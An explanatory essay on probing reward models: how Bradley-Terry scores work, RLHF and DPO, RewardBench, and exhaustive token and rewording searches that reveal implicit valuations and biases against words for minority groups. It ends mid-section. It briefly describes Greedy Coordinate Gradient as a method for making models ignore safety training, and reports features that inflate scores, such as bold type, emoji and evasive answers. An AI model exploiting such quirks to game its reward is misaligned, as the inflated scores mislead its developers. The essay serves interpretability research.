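# Probing reward models directly to find what they value

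## What a reward model is and what its scores mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward score. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system judged which of two responses was better, raising the score of the preferred response relative to the other. The language model that users eventually talk to is then trained to produce responses that score highly. When the judgments come from people, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

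Developers have usually tested and documented the finished language model at length and paid much less attention to the reward model that graded it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) call reward models "the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems" and propose to probe them directly. That description is open to dispute. Reading values off the scores first requires knowing what they mean, and a single score means almost nothing on its own.

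### From written guidelines to a score

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, shows the usual way to gather human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for each labelling task and used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations (the dataset covered about 13,000 prompts). For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so ranking nine responses gives 36.

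To build the reward model, the researchers removed the fine-tuned language model's final layer, which produces words, and trained the rest to output a single number. The reward model had 6 billion parameters. In the last stage, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

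Norms enter this chain in several places, and some of them conflict. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from different priorities than the ones used to judge the result. The contractors also disagreed with one another, with pairs giving the same verdict 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the contractors predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of contractors outside the training group with 69.6%. Even where people disagree, the reward model gives each response a single score, which leaves out much of the disagreement.

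### What a difference between two scores means

The link between scores and judgments is a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

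Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose two responses score 2.0 and 0.6. The difference is 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, so the model implies about an 80% chance that a rater prefers the first response. The odds are e^1.4, or about four to one.

Training works backwards from the verdicts to the scores. For each pair, with y⁺ the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ the other, the loss is

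loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and the training procedure changes the network's weights to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible. If the rater did choose the first response in the example, the loss is 0.22. If the rater chose the second, it is 1.62, and the correction to the weights is correspondingly larger.

Now add a constant c(x) to every score for the prompt x. The difference becomes

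[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

and the loss stays exactly where it was. Scores of 102.0 and 100.6 imply the same 80% as 2.0 and 0.6. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and nothing in the comparisons pins it down. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a term, and note that both then predict the same preferences. Ouyang and colleagues made use of this freedom when they shifted their reward model so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored zero on average. More data would not remove it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied several kinds of reward learning and found that multiple reward functions often fit the data equally well even with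 unlimited data.

So a score of 5 for a poem and a score of 3 for a piece of code do not mean that the poem is the better response. A real network's constants are not random, because the network is one smooth function of the text and will tend to treat similar prompts similarly. But that regularity comes from the network, not from raters' judgments. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong a preference is, states that comparisons have meaning only between items that similar training comparisons connect. If raters compared only poems with poems and code with code, the data do not determine how poems rank against code. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) add in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the classical theory of the Bradley-Terry model, which concerns players who compete repeatedly, does not carry over directly to a single network that must score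 every possible prompt and response.

The 80% may itself be unreliable. Raters usually judge each pair only once, so the training data show which response won but not how consistently raters would prefer it. A model can keep lowering its loss on these data by widening the gap between the two scores without limit. According to *ResponseRank*, the smoothness of neural networks helps keep the gaps finite, but scores can still be overconfident. In simulations where the true utilities were known, a standard Bradley-Terry model trained on 50 comparisons learned score differences that had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.53 with the true differences. The size of a gap therefore gives some information about the strength of a preference, but it is quite noisy. It is probably noisier still for responses unlike those that raters saw, such as one-word answers, since raters usually compare paragraphs.

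Scales also vary between models because developers use different training objectives. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, a difference of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to one. But ArmoRM, a popular open reward model, predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and blends them into one score, so its score differences need not be log odds. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, measured how much the scores of sentences about various occupations moved when a female pronoun replaced a male one. The average shift was 26.975 for a model called Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM. They attribute this gap of four orders of magnitude to the models' scales and warn against reading it as a difference in bias.

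So they compare models using measures that depend only on which response scored higher. The table groups the common measures by which changes to the scores leave them unaffected.

| Measure | Withstands a constant c(x) per prompt | Withstands a change of scale |
|---|---|---|
| A single score, or an average of scores over different prompts | no | no |
| A score difference within one prompt | yes | no |
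| A response's rank among responses to one prompt | yes | yes |
| A win rate: how often one kind of response outscores another to the same prompt | yes | yes |

Ranks and win rates discard the size of score differences, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Within one model, those differences are worth keeping.

### From scores to a trained language model

The size of a difference matters because the next stage of training acts on it. Developers want responses with high scores, but they don't want the language model to wander into odd text where the reward model is no longer accurate. So they subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model, written π₀. The trained model π maximises

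E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π produces, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π₀. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to 1. The trained model's probability for a response is proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(βr), though actual training only approximates this. The notation follows *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). From here on, a large β means a weak penalty and strong pressure from the reward. Ouyang and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues instead use β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of β here.

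Taking the ratio for two responses gets rid of Z(x):

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = exp(β · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]) · π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce the two responses from the earlier example. The trained model will produce the first about four times as often as the second if β = 1, and about 67 times as often if β = 3. The constant c(x) cancels here as well, so it does not affect the ideal trained model, but doubling all the scores has the same effect as doubling β. The starting model still matters, because a response that π₀ almost never produces stays rare unless its score is far above the rest.

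Two reward models can therefore rank every response identically and still produce different language models. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example in which one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A human reader would hardly notice the difference, yet training on the raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about ten. The researchers transform the score so that gains flatten out above the reference answer, which reduces the factor to 1.01. The transformation doesn't change the ranking, so probing a reward model through ranks alone would miss this kind of difference.

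### Rewards without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution above also runs in reverse. Solve it for r and the result is

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + (1/β) · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is another free constant and cancels in every comparison. The rest is an implicit reward, a score computed from the log probabilities of two language models. If training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another, their implicit rewards differ by log 4 when β = 1, and the Bradley-Terry model converts this difference to an 80% probability that the first response is preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model on the preference pairs in one stage, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

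Christian and colleagues extend the idea to any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other. (Their formula multiplies the logarithm by β where their definition gives 1/β, but this doesn't change the rankings when β is positive.) An implicit reward may predict human judgments less well than a network trained to predict them. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report that Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter DPO model, had an accuracy of 52.8% on older sets of human preference data, barely above chance. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, reached 74.3% on the same data.

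Developers can also ask a language model for its verdict in words. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that language models can naturally act as generative reward models in this way. Such a judge may grade one response at a time or pick the best of several, and developers often give it a rubric, a written list of what to look for. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the judge sees a prompt with four shuffled responses, sometimes with a written evaluation guide, and names the best. This kind of judge returns a choice, with no score to use in the Bradley-Terry formula, but its win rates can still be compared with those of an ordinary reward model.

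### Accuracy on a benchmark

Developers mostly compare reward models by accuracy, and RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, set the pattern. Each of its 2,985 items consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the reward model gets the item right if the chosen response scores higher. A coin flip would get 50%. The items fall under four headings:

- Chat pairs a strong answer with a clearly weaker one.
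- Chat Hard contains trick questions and answers that look good but respond to a slightly different request.
- Safety tests whether a refusal outscores a harmful answer, and also whether a proper answer outscores a needless refusal when a harmless question merely contains an alarming word.
- Reasoning sets correct code or mathematics against versions with errors.

The fifth part of RewardBench consisted of the older preference datasets and counted half as much as each of the other parts in the overall score. Researchers have also used RewardBench to find models to study. Christian and colleagues, for example, chose the ten reward models for their 2025 work from its leaderboard.

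High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good language model after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced the old prompts with new human-written ones. Most items have one correct response and three wrong ones. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and the authors report that its scores correlate strongly with performance in later use.

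### Implicit valuations

Because a benchmark like RewardBench needs known correct answers, Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs of responses with a verifiable reason why one is better, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. That choice leaves out most of what people would call values. Two reward models could rank every pair involving a bug the same way and still differ in whether they score freedom above love. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that, across 24 models, the RewardBench score had practically no correlation (−0.09) with the size of a model's gender bias on their pronoun test.

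Probing is meant to find *implicit valuations*, which are stable patterns in what a reward model scores high or low that nobody wrote down as criteria. The term describes scores and doesn't imply that the network wants anything. A high score that vanishes when somebody rephrases the question isn't stable, so it doesn't count. Neither does a pattern that the guidelines specify, such as scoring a refusal to help with a bomb above a recipe for one. A general tendency to score longer answers higher probably does count. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between length and reward, and it is hard to imagine a developer instructing raters to reward length as such.

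Stated criteria and implicit valuations can be hard to separate, because a written criterion may have effects it doesn't mention. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that some reward models give very low scores to words for certain minority groups, and they suspect that training against harmful text is the cause. This could happen without any guideline mentioning those groups, so the pattern counts as an implicit valuation even if a stated criterion produced it.

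An implicit valuation is also different from a model's answer to a question about its values. A standard reward model outputs only a score, so it can't answer such a question. A finished language model will answer, but the KL penalty and its training to refuse certain requests also shape that answer, which may not match what the reward model scored highly.

Researchers use three kinds of probe to find what a reward model implicitly values. In exhaustive token search, they pose a short question, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and have the model score every token in its vocabulary (the words and word fragments from which language models build text) as a one-token answer. In rewording, they change the question, for example by asking for the worst thing instead of the best, and compare the two rankings, because raw scores can't be compared across prompts. With controlled pairs, they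 keep the prompt fixed and change one feature of the response, such as a pronoun, so that the difference in scores measures the effect of that feature.

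## Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Llama 3, a family of open language models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000. These vocabularies are small enough that a reward model built on either one can score every possible one-token answer to a question, so nobody has to guess in advance which words will be interesting. Christian and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper. They took the idea loosely from the programmer Bruce Dawson, who had argued for testing mathematical functions on every floating-point number because there are only four billion of them.

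### How the search works

The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a question that invites a short answer with a clear positive or negative charge. The exhaustive token search then has four steps:

1. Put the question in the user's turn of a conversation.
2. Put a single token in the assistant's turn, as the whole answer.
3. Run the reward model and record the score.
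4. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, then sort the tokens by score.

The tokens at the top of the list are called optimal and those at the bottom pessimal. All the scores are for the same prompt, so the free constant c(x) doesn't affect the ranking.

Many tokens are word fragments, text in other languages and scripts, pieces of computer code, emoji, stretches of whitespace or control tokens. A common word usually has several tokens, because "love", "Love" and "love" with a space in front are separate tokens. Rare words that the vocabulary splits into pieces, and phrases such as "unconditional love", have no token of their own, so they aren't scored.

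The study covered ten reward models. Nine had between 3 and 27 billion parameters and were among the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. The tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Four are based on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3, and scoring every token with all ten takes about 1.8 million scores for one question. Scoring every two-token answer would take about 65 billion scores for a single Gemma-based model, so the exhaustive search covers only one-token answers. None of the ten came from a major AI lab. Christian and colleagues say that no such lab had openly released a reward model at that point, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the reward models behind commercial assistants.

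### Why not read a language model's probabilities?

A more conventional method is to ask a fine-tuned language model the question and rank every token by its probability of coming next. The researchers tried this and found that common words such as "The" and "A" took many of the top places.

A language model's probability measures how likely a token is to come next, and "The" is a good way to begin "The greatest thing ever is love". A reward model scores "The" as the complete answer, and as a complete answer it is poor. A trained language model's probabilities also depend on the starting model, so they don't show on their own whether an answer is likely because the reward favoured it or because it was already likely before training.

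The practical complaint about "The" applies mainly to the Gemma models that Google had only pretrained. In the lists that Christian and colleagues published, "The" mostly ranks first for those models, with "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" also near the top. "Love" ranks first for four of the five instruction-tuned models. The researchers note that a differently worded prompt might have produced answers closer to those of the reward models.

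The lowest-ranked tokens are a better reason to use reward models. For the language models, the least likely tokens include "RotationOrder", foreign word fragments and English words in eighteenth-century spelling. These rank low because hardly anyone would answer a question that way, which has little to do with value. A low reward score may reflect a judgment, because training lowers the scores of responses that raters rejected.

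### Two models from one developer

The most informative comparison is between two reward models from the developer Ray2333, one built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the other on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Christian and colleagues note in their 2026 follow-up that the developer used the same preference data for both. The table shows selected tokens from the top and bottom of each list, leaving out repeats that differ only in spacing. Scores are comparable only within a column.

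| | Gemma-based model (2B) | Llama-based model (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | LOVE (4.594), felicity (4.469), love (4.344), sonder (4.219), Wonder (4.188), HOPE (4.156), miracle (3.859) | freedom (3.359), LOVE (3.250), LIFE (3.203), CONNECTION (2.969), imagination (2.844), Opportunity (2.641) |
| Among the lowest | words for murder and rape, the name Hitler, several slurs (−9.25 to −9.625) | .assertFalse (−11.438), homosexuals (−11.312), jihadists (−11.062), .startswith (−11.000) |

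"Sonder" is a word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid and complex as one's own. It is obscure, but it ranks near the top of the 256,000 tokens and fits with the others there, which are mostly about feeling and attachment. The Llama-based model also scores love highly, but it puts "freedom" first and ranks "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience" high. The researchers describe this as a more individualistic and active picture of what people value.

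The two lists differ even more at the bottom. Of the 22 lowest tokens for the Gemma-based model, half are words for killing or rape, and the rest include "ransomware", a swear word and slurs. For the Llama-based model, 18 of the 22 lowest are fragments of code or rows of symbols. Christian and colleagues suggest that the Gemma-based model's list shows the influence of training for harmlessness, and the Llama-based model's list shows stronger traces of training for helpfulness.

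That explanation is hard to reconcile with the shared preference data. If both models learned from the same judgments, the difference can't come from a greater emphasis on harmlessness in one dataset. The base models are a more likely source. The vocabularies may also contribute, since a piece of code that is one token for Llama may be several for Gemma, which would keep it off the Gemma list.

### Words for minority groups

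The lowest-scoring tokens include words for groups of people, alongside violent words and code. Of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the Llama-based model's vocabulary, "homosexuals" has the second-lowest score, below "jihadists", and the singular scores only slightly higher. In the Gemma-based model, a plural noun for Black people is among the 22 lowest, along with slurs. Developers presumably want slurs to score low, but they are very unlikely to have wanted the same for an ordinary word for gay people.

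Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training lowers the scores of words for minority groups, because these words may appear far more often in unsafe or rejected responses than in preferred ones. Each time a rejected response contains such a word, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes that response's score down, and the network can do this partly by lowering its score for the word itself. The loss does not distinguish a slur from a group's ordinary name if both occur mostly in rejected responses. The researchers cite a similar problem in hate-speech detection, where classifiers flagged harmless text because it contained words such as "Muslim" or "mosque".

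This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers inferred it from the scores and did not count how often the words occur in preferred and rejected responses. They also note that poor documentation of training data makes it difficult to trace a model's behaviour to any specific choice. A direct test would be to count the words, balance the data and retrain the model.

A low rank alone also does not show that a model scores minorities below majorities, because almost no noun for a kind of person is a sensible answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. In the Gemma-based model, "pathologist" scores −9.250, exactly the same as the noun for Black people. A comparison with words for majority groups would settle the matter, ideally in sentences where either word makes sense. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why "homosexuals" ranks second from last, or why both models rank words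 for minority groups so close to the bottom.

### The shape of the scores and the agreement between models

Most tokens score low and a few score very much higher. Statisticians measure this kind of lopsidedness with skewness:

skewness = E[(r − μ)³] / s³

where μ is the mean score and s is the standard deviation. The result is zero for a symmetrical distribution and positive when the long tail is on the high side. Like a rank, it withstands both an added constant and a change of scale, so it suits comparisons between models whose raw scores have little in common. The mean score for the "greatest thing" question ranged from −30.4 for a Skywork model to 16.6 for a model called QRM-Llama3.1-8B, while ArmoRM's scores had a variance below 0.001.

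The skewness was positive for all ten models, ranging from 0.07 to 1.76. Two versions of one Skywork model had values of 0.88 and 0.07 despite having the same base model and parameter count, so those two features alone don't determine the skew. In Ray2333's Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring token was about seven standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest-scoring was about three below it.

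Christian and colleagues consider a positive skew appropriate for RLHF. Training moves the language model towards high-scoring responses, so the distinctions at the top matter most. The skew could also come largely from the question, which has a few good answers and a huge number of bad ones. Any competent grader would probably produce a long tail of high scores. If so, we can learn little about values from it.

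The low scores are close together, so a reward model with this score distribution separates bad answers from terrible ones less finely than it separates good from excellent. Six of the 22 lowest tokens in the Gemma-based model tie at −9.500. Scores in that region differ in steps of one sixteenth, presumably because the network computed them in a low-precision number format, so the exact order of the lowest tokens means little.

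To compare the rankings of different models, the researchers used Kendall's τ. Take every pair of tokens and count the pairs that two models put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). Leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. All the correlations between the ten models were positive, but some were much stronger than others. They tended to be stronger between models with a similar size, the same developer, the same base model or a similar place on the leaderboard. When the researchers used several thousand Wikipedia topics as answers instead of tokens, the average τ between models was 0.55. At that level, two models put a little over three quarters of all pairs of topics in the same order.

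The researchers conclude that developers can't treat similarly trained reward models as interchangeable. That seems right for the Wikipedia topics, but the evidence from the full vocabulary is harder to interpret because τ gives every pair of tokens the same weight. A large share of the pairs compare tokens like a code fragment and part of an Indonesian word, and two models that disagree about which is the worse answer don't disagree about values in any useful sense.

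### Searching for longer answers

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an optimisation method designed to find text that gets language models to ignore their safety training. They used it to optimise the reward score instead. The search starts from a string, often a row of x's. The program uses the network's gradient, which estimates how the score would respond to small changes, to choose token swaps to try. It then repeats the process from the result, keeping the number of tokens fixed. The search is not guaranteed to find the best possible answer, and different starting strings led to different results.

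In their results for Ray2333's Gemma-based model, one of the best three-token answers to the original question was the word "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks, which is Markdown for bold type. It scored 9.047, against 4.594 at most for "LOVE" on its own. Bold type therefore added about 4.5 points, roughly six times the difference between "LOVE" and "miracle". One possible reason is that assistants' answers often contain bold type, so the asterisks make a lone word look more like the responses in the training data. If so, a good part of a high score comes from resembling an assistant's usual style.

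The researchers removed "in one word" from the question and searched for answers of up to about twenty tokens. The high-scoring answers were effusive and ungrammatical, with many emoji. The top answer, which scored 9.680, praised "authentic Love" and ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend". Answers that called the question subjective also scored highly. The lowest-scoring answers, down to −16.969, were strings of code fragments and symbols. One search for a low score began with a row of the model's highest-scoring tokens, including "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", and still ended in code.

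In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues say that the longer answers show the same qualitative patterns as the single tokens. This is true of the highest-scoring answers but only partly true of the lowest. This model's lowest-scoring single tokens were mostly violent words and slurs, but in answers of three or more tokens, code largely replaced them. Code was already at the bottom among single tokens in the Llama-based model, so the contrast between the two models seems less fundamental.

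The longer search also gave more evidence of a problem with how words for minority groups are scored. The word "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring two-token answers both when the question asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst. If the word scored low only because it was a poor answer to the positive question, it should not do equally badly on the negative one. This suggests that the word itself lowers the score, as expected if the researchers' hypothesis about harmlessness data is right. In each case, however, the other token was a piece of code, which probably contributed to the low score.

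### How much an extreme score can show

The Bradley-Terry model turns these scores into claims about raters, and some of those claims are believable. Take the lower-scoring of the two "LOVE" tokens in the Gemma-based model:

σ(4.562 − 3.859) = σ(0.703) ≈ 0.67

If the scores are right, about two in three raters would choose "LOVE", ranked first, over "miracle", ranked twenty-second, so the difference between those ranks may be small.

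Some differences are too small to interpret. Christian and colleagues note that the Gemma-based model ranks "miraculous" above "miracle", even though the question asks for a thing and "miracle" fits the grammar better. They infer that the model gives more weight to emotional content than to grammar. But the two scores differ by only 0.016, which corresponds to a 50.4% preference for "miraculous", so the words are practically tied.

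The effect of capital letters gives a rough idea of how large a gap between scores has to be before it deserves attention. In the Llama-based model, "LOVE" scores 3.250, "Love" 2.672 and "love" 2.281. The gap between "LOVE" and "love" is nearly a full point, which implies a preference of about 72% for "LOVE", and surely no rater cares that much about capitals. The finding that this model puts freedom ahead of love also depends on capitalization. Lower-case "freedom" beats lower-case "love" with an implied probability of 75%, but it beats "LOVE" with only 53%. The contrast between the two models is more reliable than either model's top-ranked token. In the Gemma-based model, no spelling of "freedom" is among the 22 highest tokens, so it scores at least 0.7 points below "LOVE".

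The gap between the top and the bottom has the opposite problem. In the Gemma-based model it is

4.594 − (−9.625) = 14.219

and e^14.219 is about 1.5 million. Taken literally, a rater would choose the worst token over the best once in 1.5 million comparisons.

No realistic set of ratings could show odds of 1.5 million to one. According to the figures in the 2026 paper, the developer trained these models on roughly 710,000 preference pairs. Suppose every pair had consisted of the same two answers, and every rater had chosen the same one. By a standard rule of thumb, n trials without an exception are still compatible with a true exception rate of up to 3/n, which here is about one in 236,000. Even those ratings couldn't show that the true rate was as low as one in 1.5 million. Real raters also make mistakes. If one verdict in a hundred is a mistaken click, the odds in the data can't go much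 beyond 99 to one, which corresponds to a gap of 4.6.

Bradley-Terry gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 115 to one, B beats C at the same odds and C beats D likewise, the model implies odds of about 1.5 million to one for A over D, even if nobody has compared those two. This inference is legitimate when raters have compared each adjacent pair, but it is very unlikely that they compared "LOVE" with "felicity", or "felicity" with anything. The order of the highest and lowest tokens is credible, since few people would call murder the greatest thing ever, but the size of the gap between them is an extrapolation.

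Each score combines a stable pattern the model has learned with some error, so sorting 256,000 tokens by score favors those whose errors raised their scores. A single odd word near the top, such as "sonder", is therefore weak evidence. A cluster of related words is much better evidence, because random errors would rarely raise the scores of many related words together. The 2026 paper relies mostly on groups for its main comparisons. Christian and colleagues took 263 words that psychologists had already sorted into categories and compared the median rank of each category.

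### Are one-token answers too unusual?

Raters usually compare paragraphs, so few training pairs will have contained a one-word response, and probably no rater had to choose between "bliss" and ".assertFalse". The reward model still scores such responses, because a neural network returns a number for any input. The objection to exhaustive token search is that it mostly shows how the model scores inputs that it wasn't trained on and that developers hardly ever give it.

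The researchers reply that the question explicitly asks for one word, so a helpful assistant should give a one-word answer. This is a good defence of "freedom" and "love" but not of the code fragments, which are strange answers to any question. In the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues add that their results were consistent across 54 versions of the prompt, up from three in the first paper. This suggests that the results don't depend on the exact wording, but the answers were still single words, so it doesn't address their distance from the training data. The researchers also cite the longer sequences as preliminary evidence that the single-token findings generalise. But the strings that GCG produces are at least as unusual as single words, because the search ends in broken grammar and emoji, which are also unlike the text that raters covered.

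Christian and colleagues concede part of the objection in their 2025 paper. They write that single-token responses place "strong bounds on interpretability" and that they did not formally test their main hypotheses on longer text. They also say it is unclear how the scores interact with the starting model and the KL penalty during training.

The top of the list may be the best evidence that scores for single tokens are meaningful. If they weren't, the 22 highest-scoring tokens out of 256,000 would not all be warm and fairly plausible answers to the question. The Gemma-based model has evidently carried something over from full responses to single words. There is no similar evidence for the bottom of the list, because those tokens have no right order to compare the scores with.

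The bottom of the ranking also matters less for training, at least for the code tokens. A language model would practically never answer this question with ".assertFalse", and lowering a probability that is already close to zero changes nothing. The top scores affect answers the model might really give. Words for minority groups are a harder case. Hardly anyone would answer the question with "homosexuals", but the word occurs in many ordinary responses about history, law or health, and a good paragraph could score lower because it contains the word. A search over single tokens can only suggest this problem. Confirming it would require comparing the scores of two paragraphs that differ only in that word.

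## Rewording the question

"What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and "What is the best thing in the world? Please answer in one word only." are practically the same question. If a reward model scores "love" above "freedom" for one wording and below it for the other, the ranking reflects the phrasing rather than a stable valuation. The ranking should also reverse when the question is reversed, so a model that scores "love" above "despair" as the greatest thing should score "despair" above "love" as the worst thing.

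Let x and x′ be two wordings of the same question and x⁻ its opposite. A reward model values y₁ above y₂ if

r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂), r(x′, y₁) > r(x′, y₂) and r(x⁻, y₁) < r(x⁻, y₂)

Each inequality compares two answers to the same prompt, so the free constants cancel. The reversal makes sense only when both answers are reasonable. "Love" is a poor answer to a question about the worst thing ever, but ".assertFalse" is probably worse, so we can't conclude anything if "love" scores higher both times.

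### "Greatest", "best" and "worst"

Christian and colleagues (2025) repeated the exhaustive token search with "best" and then "worst" in place of "greatest". To tell positive words from negative ones, they used two word lists compiled by human experts. BING labels each word positive or negative, and AFINN-111 rates words from −5 to 5. They then fitted one line to the scores of the positive words and another to those of the negative words. The slope is the change in score for each step in sentiment, so a steep slope means that the model scores strong words very differently from mild ones.

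For "greatest", positive words scored higher than negative words. The slope was steeper among the positive words, both on average (t(9) = 2.6, p < 0.05) and in eight of the ten models. "Best" produced very similar scores, and the slope was steeper among the positive words in nine models. For "worst", the negative words scored higher. The slope was steeper among the negative words on average, but in only five of the ten models.

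The reversal of high- and low-scoring words is good evidence that the models respond to the question and don't just reward cheerful words. The evidence about slopes is weaker. If the counts only record which slope was steeper, coin flips would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, and their most likely result is five. The ten models also aren't independent, since Skywork and Ray2333 each developed three of them.

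Christian and colleagues compare the change in slopes to a framing effect in people. In 1993 research by Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, participants considered two holidays, one with striking attractions and striking drawbacks and one with few of either. People tended to pick the striking holiday both when asked which they preferred and when asked which to cancel. These answers are inconsistent, because cancelling one of the two holidays means keeping the other.

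The reward models' behavior is less odd, because "What is the best thing ever?" and "What is the worst thing ever?" have different correct answers, and a sensible grader would pay attention to different words for each. For the "best" question, the grader has to distinguish pleasant things from wonderful ones, but "drizzle" and "murder" are both wrong answers. A closer parallel would be to show a judge the same two responses and ask which is better, then which is worse. An ordinary reward model can't be tested this way because it only returns a score.

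The researchers also suggest that asking raters which response is better may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses, where safety training needs them to be sensitive. The idea is interesting, but the word scores don't test it. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response won and which lost, so asking for the worse response would change the training data only if raters then gave different verdicts, as the people choosing holidays did. Collecting both kinds of verdict on the same pairs would show whether they do.

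### Why "worst" is not the inverse of "best"

Christian and colleagues found that plotting tokens' scores for "best" against their scores for "worst" produced roughly a funnel shape. A great many tokens scored badly for both questions, others scored well for one and badly for the other, and a thin tail scored well for both. If a reward model scored "worst" as the inverse of "best", the plot would show a falling line.

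Adding and subtracting the two scores helps to make sense of this. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Score for "best" | Score for "worst" | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| despair | −4 | 3 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| depends | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a code fragment | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Half the sum of a token's two scores measures how well it does as an answer regardless of whether the question asks for the best or the worst. Half the difference (best minus worst) measures how much better it does as a good thing than as a bad thing, which is closer to what people mean by a valuation. Adding a constant to all the scores for one question shifts every token equally, so it doesn't affect rankings by either quantity. It does move the zero point, so the method can rank "love" above "despair" but can't use a difference of zero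 to identify a neutral word.

Christian and colleagues ranked the tokens as answers to both the "greatest thing" and the "worst thing" questions. The difference between the two scores ran roughly from "love" at one end to "despair" at the other. The tokens that scored well for both questions included noncommittal answers such as "depends", refusals such as "impossible", and "sonder". Because "sonder" also scored well as the worst thing, some of its high score as the greatest thing has nothing to do with being good.

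The researchers also found that taboo and toxic words scored low on both questions, so a slur's low score on the "greatest" question may mostly reflect avoidance of the word. This fits their hypothesis about harmlessness training.

Longer answers show a similar pattern. The researchers ran their gradient-based search on Ray2333's Gemma-based model with the question "What is the worst thing ever?" One search began with a row of x's and ended with an evasive answer that contained "Never measurable, debated" and scored 7.523. Christian and colleagues suggest that the model may avoid negative sentiment even where the question calls for it.

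The researchers also note that the best answers to "worst" generally scored lower than the best answers to "best". Raw scores can't be compared across prompts, so the range within each prompt is more informative. Among three-token answers, the gap between the highest and lowest scores found was 22.0 for "greatest", 20.7 for "best" and 17.1 for "worst". The model seems to reward a good answer to the negative question less strongly, although the search may have missed better answers.

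### Common words score higher

Christian and colleagues also checked whether a word's score depends on how common it is. For each model and question, they tested whether the score rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency, taken from a reference work on written and spoken English. They then repeated the test with sentiment held constant, because positive words tend to be more common in English. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, in which more common words scored significantly higher (p < 0.05).

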